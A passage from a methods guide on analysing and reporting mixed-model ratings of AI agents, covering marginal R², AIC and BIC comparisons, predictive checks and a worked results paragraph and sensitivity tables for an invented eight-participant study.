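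The 0.294 reflects about 30 fixed effects, including participants' age, their attitudes to AI, and whether they had rated any single reply in the conversation as poor, so it is not the share of variance due to the agents. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, the choice of agent accounts for about 4% of the variance and a poor rating for a reply accounts for about 10%. A poor rating for a reply is expected to predict the overall rating because the same person gave both ratings for the same conversation.

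Suh and colleagues give p-values without standard errors, but readers can recover these too. Plain GPT-4 scored 0.350 points lower than a version instructed to be empathetic (p = 0.015), which implies a standard error of about 0.14 and an interval from 0.07 to 0.63 points lower. The table should have included a column of standard errors so that readers wouldn't have to calculate them.

Marginal R² can even measure technical faults. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four versions of a language model on each of four topics and rated them from 0 to 100. One version was unmodified, and another received information about the user in its instructions. The researchers trained the third further on many people's preferences, and the fourth on both those and the user's own.

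The main model of these ratings has a marginal R² of 0.150. But in some conversations participants saw an error message instead of a reply, and an error at the start lowered the rating by about 56 points. A model with only the terms for these errors already has a marginal R² of 0.127. After Kirk and colleagues dropped the affected conversations, language model version and conversation topic together had a marginal R² of 0.030.

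Their model has a random intercept for participants, with a variance of 144 (a standard deviation of 12 points), and a residual variance of 476 (22 points). It has no random slopes, so it assumes that everyone has the same preferences among the four versions. The fourth version scored 5.8 points above the unmodified one, a gap large enough to remain significant under any plausible variation between people. The 1.46-point gap between the third and fourth versions is less certain (standard error 0.68, p = 0.03). If that gap varied between people with a standard deviation of about 8 points, it would no longer be significant at the 0.05 level. Kirk and colleagues describe the extra benefit of training on individual preferences as marginal.

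They do set a good example by reporting six ways of handling the errors side by side. The advantage of the fourth version stayed between 5.8 and 6.3 points, while that of the third, which had the most errors, ranged from 2.3 to 5.8. The table also shows that reporting the number of groups can help readers spot mistakes. It lists 399 participants for all six analyses, including those with 8,460 ratings, which would require about 530 people at 16 ratings each. The figure of 399 fits only the analysis that excluded everyone who saw an error, and was probably copied to the others by mistake.

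### AIC and likelihood comparisons

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score for comparing models, equals twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. Lower is better. With REML, AIC is valid only for comparing models with the same fixed effects, because changing the fixed effects changes which combinations of the data the likelihood describes.

In the invented study, comparisons based on the REML version of AIC depend on how the agents are coded. With codes of −1/2 and +1/2, the models with and without the agent effect have practically equal AICs. With codes of −1 and +1, the model without the agent effect scores 1.4 points better, although the predictions are unchanged. With ordinary maximum likelihood, the model with the agent effect scores 1.4 points better under either coding. In lme4, the `anova` function refits models by maximum likelihood before comparing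 them, but the `AIC` function does not.

Even with maximum likelihood estimation, the likelihood-ratio test of the agent effect gives too small a p-value for eight participants (0.065, compared with 0.10 from the t-test).

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with the logarithm of the sample size, but the sample size is ambiguous when a few people give many ratings. R uses the 480 ratings, so the penalty is 6.2 per parameter and BIC is lower for the model without the agent effect. With the eight participants as the sample size, the penalty is 2.1 and BIC is lower for the model with the effect. The second choice is easier to defend here because the information about the agent effect comes mainly from differences between the eight people.

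A better fit also does not show that the agents differ. Adding the random intercept lowers −2 times the log-likelihood by about 130, the random slope by about 9 and the agent effect by about 3. Comparing the full model with one that has none of these terms would therefore show an improvement of about 140, nearly all of it due to differences in leniency, which the random intercept captures.

### Checks that work with eight participants

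The 480 residuals are plenty for studying individual turns. Plotting them against the model's predictions shows whether ratings bunch at the ends of the scale, and plotting them against turn number shows drift within sessions. The residual standard deviation is also worth calculating for each participant. If everyone's true value were 1.2, a single participant's figure would fall between about 1.0 and 1.4 in 95% of cases, so someone with 0.6 clearly rates more uniformly than the rest.

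Eight random slopes are too few to check whether they are normally distributed. Plotting each participant's B-minus-A difference with its own interval is more informative than a formal test because it shows any unusual participants.

In a predictive check, the analyst simulates new ratings from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. In the invented study, a participant two standard deviations more lenient than average would have a mean rating of 6.2. About 14% of this person's simulated ratings would round to 8 or higher, which the scale does not allow. For an average participant, the figure is below 1%. If several participants were that lenient, an ordinal model would be a better choice.

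Some predictive checks are almost impossible to fail. In studies simulated from this model, the standard deviation of the eight differences would usually fall anywhere between 0.29 and 0.89, so an observed value inside that range is little evidence for the model.

Checking predictions on held-out data requires leaving out whole participants. The model's predictions would typically be off by about 1.2 points for a new turn by one of the same eight people and by about 1.5 points for a new person. Holding out random turns measures only the error for the same eight people, even when the paper's claim is about new users.

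### A results paragraph and table

*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* distinguishes decisions researchers make before collecting or analysing data from those they make during the analysis. A paper should make the same distinction for every simplification of the model. A report on the invented study, using the eight differences from the bootstrap example, could read as follows.

> Eight participants each rated 30 turns with agent A and 30 with agent B on a scale from 1 to 7. Four started with agent A and four with agent B. We excluded no participants or turns and analyzed all 480 ratings. We fitted a linear mixed model by REML in lme4, with the agents coded −1/2 (A) and +1/2 (B) and a random intercept and random slope for each participant. Before collecting data, we decided to set the correlation between intercept and slope to zero, because we could not estimate it well from eight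 participants. The fit converged and was not singular. Agent B scored 0.40 points higher than A (95% interval −0.09 to 0.89; *t* = 1.92 with 7 Satterthwaite degrees of freedom; *p* = 0.10). Six of the eight participants gave B the higher average rating. The difference varied between participants with a standard deviation of 0.50 (95% interval 0.24 to 1.16). These results do not establish which agent people prefer on average.

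| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.60 | 3.92 to 5.28 | 8 participants |
| B minus A | 0.40 | −0.09 to 0.89 | 8 participants |
| Standard deviation of participants' overall level | 0.80 | 0.52 to 1.65 | 8 participants |
| Standard deviation of participants' B-minus-A difference | 0.50 | 0.24 to 1.16 | 8 participants |
| Residual standard deviation | 1.20 | 1.13 to 1.28 | 480 ratings |

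*Intervals for the standard deviations use the chi-squared method, with noise subtracted for the two participant components. Marginal R² is 0.02 and conditional R² is 0.34.*

If the fit is singular, researchers need to say so and name the analysis they used instead, for example, "The estimated slope variance was zero, so we report the paired t-test as our main result." If they removed a term because the software gave a warning, they should name the term, quote the warning and show the result from at least one other fitting algorithm.

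A second table can show how much the result depends on the researchers' choices.

| Alternative analysis | B minus A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test on participants' averages | 0.40 | −0.09 to 0.89 |
| Adding a term for first or second session | 0.40 | −0.11 to 0.91 |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior with scale 1 on the slope standard deviation | 0.40 | −0.09 to 0.89 |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior with scale 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.73 |
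| Leaving out the participant who most prefers B | 0.27 | −0.19 to 0.72 |
| Leaving out the participant who most prefers A | 0.53 | 0.08 to 0.99 |

Leaving out the participant who most prefers A would make the difference significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. With so few people, one exclusion can change the conclusion, so the paper should explain each exclusion, state whether the researchers set the rule in advance, and report the result with everyone included.
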